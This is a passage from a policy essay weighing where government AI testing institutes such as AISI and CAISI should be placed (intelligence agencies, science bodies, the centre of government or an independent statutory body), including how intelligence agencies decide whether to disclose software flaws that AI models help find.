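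The US government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Officials had first considered ten of them in earlier years. The government did not know how many of the 39 had been patched by their suppliers. The number of flaws that officials reviewed is secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share they disclosed. Officials can also exclude some flaws from review, as Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes.

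Fortune (2016) reported an estimate by the researcher Jason Healey that the NSA held only dozens of usable flaws. He based it on interviews, public documents and budget figures. The estimate is evidence against claims of a stockpile of thousands, but it is ten years old and predates AI that can search code at scale.

Disclosure figures also don't show whether, or for how long, an agency used a flaw before reporting it. In 2015 current and former officials said the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before telling suppliers about them (Lincoln Daily News). A flaw that an agency exploits for three years and then reports counts as one disclosure, the same as a flaw it reports on the first day.

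Keeping flaws secret also risks theft. A group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and companies including Microsoft had to repair their systems. In 2017 the US government changed its process to put more emphasis on disclosing flaws (MarketBeat). In January 2020 Microsoft for the first time publicly credited the NSA with reporting a flaw (Fortune, 2020). These changes suggest that rules can influence an agency that also carries out attacks, although the reform came only after a damaging leak.

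### One flaw that both sides use

A GCHQ researcher might use an AI model to find a flaw that lets outsiders into a remote-access product without a password. In this example, about 500 British public bodies use the product, and so does a foreign intelligence service that GCHQ wants to watch. The situation is realistic. The NSA reportedly tested Anthropic's Mythos model on Microsoft's software in the spring of 2026 and was impressed by the early trials (eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). Almost every government runs Microsoft's products on its networks.

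GCHQ's technical panel would first work out who uses the product, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. The Equity Board would then have three main options.

- **Disclose it.** The supplier writes a patch, and the foreign service installs it too, so GCHQ loses its way in. Criminals can study the patch to learn about the flaw, and the 500 public bodies have to install it before the criminals work out an attack.
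- **Retain it.** GCHQ gets the intelligence. The 500 bodies remain exposed to anyone else who discovers the flaw, and they do not know that they need to look for intruders.
- **Retain it but protect British systems quietly.** GCHQ could advise the public bodies to restrict access to the product without saying why. A warning to 500 organisations would probably leak, though, and private users would get no help.

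This choice depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find the flaw. RAND research cited in Tuncdogan's RUSI commentary found that secret flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. If flaws stop being useful at a steady rate, GCHQ would have about a 13 per cent chance of losing the use of this one within a year. If AI cut the average to six months, the chance would rise to about 86 per cent. The six-month figure is hypothetical, but the average is likely to fall to some extent. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already found new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, an open Chinese model.

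If retained flaws last six months on average, most would be useless before GCHQ's first annual review, and in many cases an enemy would have used them against Britain in the meantime. The board should disclose the flaw in this example unless GCHQ needs it for something urgent, such as watching an attack already under way. Even then, the board should set a disclosure date days or weeks away.

The outcome also depends on who finds the flaw. If a private researcher reported it to the NCSC, the process would not apply and the NCSC would disclose it. The process would also not apply if the NSA found the flaw and told GCHQ, because the British and American processes each exempt flaws that the other country has shared, according to SecurityWeek. A flaw that AISI found while testing a model fits neither case, and it is unclear how GCHQ would treat it. If AISI belonged to GCHQ, the flaw would be GCHQ's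 from the start and the board could decide to keep it secret. Suppliers have a better chance of hearing about such flaws while AISI remains outside the intelligence services.

### In a science or standards body

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made the case for a standards body in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June 2026, after reading reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He argued that published results help every later researcher, that leading developers trust CAISI's experts, and that its reports on DeepSeek's weaknesses helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also praised the NSA's skills and wanted it to work with CAISI.

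Much of the industry agreed that CAISI should be its main contact in government, according to KEYT, an American television station. The companies' preference matters while testing is voluntary, though they may prefer CAISI because it cannot punish them. A science body can also recruit people who would not want to work for a spy agency. CAISI is small, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

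A government can discuss a wider range of models when its testing is open. In August the White House told developers that its classified testing programme would exclude models that anyone can download, as DiMolfetta reported. CAISI and AISI had tested one such model, Kimi K3, in July.

However, a science ministry or commerce department usually also promotes the AI industry and may be reluctant to embarrass it. Even supportive proposals contain this conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory that would both identify security risks in AI and help promote American AI products abroad. An evaluator there who found a serious flaw in an American model would make it harder for colleagues to promote that model.

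The evidence on whether such departments test gently is mixed. AISI published blunt findings about leading models while it belonged to DSIT, which promoted the British AI industry. But the CAISI reports that Budd praised were about Chinese models, so they do not show that the Commerce Department would let CAISI publish something equally damaging about an American company.

One reply, from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, is to limit the science body, CAISI, to measurement. CAISI would supply methods that government and industry both respect, while other officials license models and enforce the rules. This would protect CAISI's relationship with developers but would not give it any influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one model days before the model went offline, but that the results made little difference to the White House's decision. The president's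 advisers and several business leaders argued over that decision among themselves.

### At the centre of government

Someone with authority over all the departments could have made them act on CAISI's results. The US Congress created the National Cyber Director to solve a coordination problem (Frazier, 2026, *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*). British ministers gave a similar reason for moving AI to the Cabinet Office when they abolished DSIT. A body close to the prime minister or president can settle disputes between ministries quickly and get a reluctant permanent secretary to respond.

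The argument for being near the leader is stronger for defence than for testing. Most repairs need cooperation from ministries that have other priorities, whereas a tester needs time, equipment and access to a model. But an office near the leader can still lack power. Frazier questions whether the National Cyber Director has the tools to deal with AI risks.

The centre of government also changes more than any other part when a new leader takes over. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, complains that the White House decides on model releases case by case, through executive orders and export controls. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, calls the president's control over frontier models dangerous and cites his record of retaliating against enemies. Its language reflects its politics, but a president of either party could use the same powers to favour a friendly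 company.

Defenders of the centre can reply that voters directly or indirectly choose presidents and prime ministers, and can remove them, but do not choose the head of a testing institute. This is a serious argument about who should decide how much risk to accept. It is weaker on who should judge whether a model can break into a network, because being elected does not make a leader's judgement more accurate.

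### What it costs to move a body

A reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Dunlop, who draws on a 2019 report by the Institute for Government. That includes buying new IT, aligning civil servants' salaries, and the work lost while staff wait to learn who they work for.

That estimate is for creating and breaking up whole departments. Moving an institute the size of AISI costs far less, particularly if its staff keep their offices and computers. The lost time may matter more than the money, because if a six-month reorganisation delays a new test range, an institute might not have a hard enough test ready for the next generation of models.

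DSIT lasted just over three years, and Dunlop notes that most of its work went back to roughly where it had been. A government can often get much of the benefit of a merger from a written agreement and an exchange of staff, so it would make sense to try those first.

### In an independent statutory body

A basis in law could protect testers from both ministers and companies. Third Way compares frontier models to cars, medicines and nuclear energy, which American regulators check before the public can use them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also calls for durable institutions and a national legal framework. The company has a commercial interest in predictable national rules, but its support suggests at least one leading developer would cooperate.

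*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no American agency can currently require a licence for an AI model, and that Congress would have to grant a new body this power explicitly. It also recommends exempting licensing rules from White House review and the usual public consultation so that they can keep up with the technology. These exemptions would make the regulator faster and more independent, but would remove two of the checks on its mistakes.

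In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Johns Hopkins University professor Gillian Hadfield backs a bill under which independent organisations would verify developers' safety work. She expects this to attract investment and talent to measurement, which receives a tiny fraction of the money that goes into building AI. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, strict verifiers may lose customers to lenient ones, so a public body would have to check the verifiers' work.

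A new independent body would start without classified intelligence, experience of live attacks or the right to access ministries' computers. Staff on loan from the cyber agency and a legal duty to share warnings could provide the intelligence and experience. The body would still find it hard to run defence from outside, because the decision to switch off a public service belongs to a minister who can answer for the consequences. The statutory model therefore suits testing much better than defending government systems.

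Formal independence also fails if the body has no money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for a stronger CAISI with a clear mandate on large-scale risks, and would leave it inside NIST. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that an earlier American bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Third Way puts the actual budget at $15 million, and the Associated Press puts it at $10 million. Whichever figure is right, more money would probably improve CAISI's tests sooner than a new legal status would.

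Most of this work on institute design consists of proposals. Few countries have an evaluation institute, and the oldest are about three years old. The institutes differ in budget and legal powers as well as in where they sit, so if AISI produces better tests than CAISI, its larger budget may be the reason.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of these arguments turn on facts that governments could investigate, often with information they already hold.

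| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Do developers hold back from intelligence agencies? | What each company gives the NSA and CAISI, how early, and with which safeguards removed |
| Do departments that promote AI test it gently? | Repeat tests by an outside team that has not seen the first results, and a comparison of internal findings with public reports |
| Do others soon find the flaws that agencies keep? | Scans of the same software with widely available models, to see whether they find the retained flaws |
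| Does a place at the centre speed up repairs? | Repair times for similar flaws before and after a move |
| Does legal independence make testers franker? | How often a body publishes damaging results before and after it gains legal protection |

GCHQ and the NSA could start on the third question immediately. They know which flaws they have kept secret, and a scan costs little. If a model that anyone can download finds half of those flaws in a weekend, the case for keeping them secret is very weak. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner could ask GCHQ for its result without publishing the flaws.

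Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If a retained flaw were known to have a 20 per cent chance of reaching an enemy within a year, an intelligence officer hoping to prevent a terrorist attack might accept that risk, and a hospital manager might not. They would also have to decide how much weight to give foreign hospitals that use the same software. Similarly, people who agree that independent experts judge models more accurately may still want an elected minister to decide which ones the public can use. Lawfare published a warning that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about such choices. A cyber agency can estimate the risk to the hospital, but its expertise gives it no special authority to say that the hospital should bear it.
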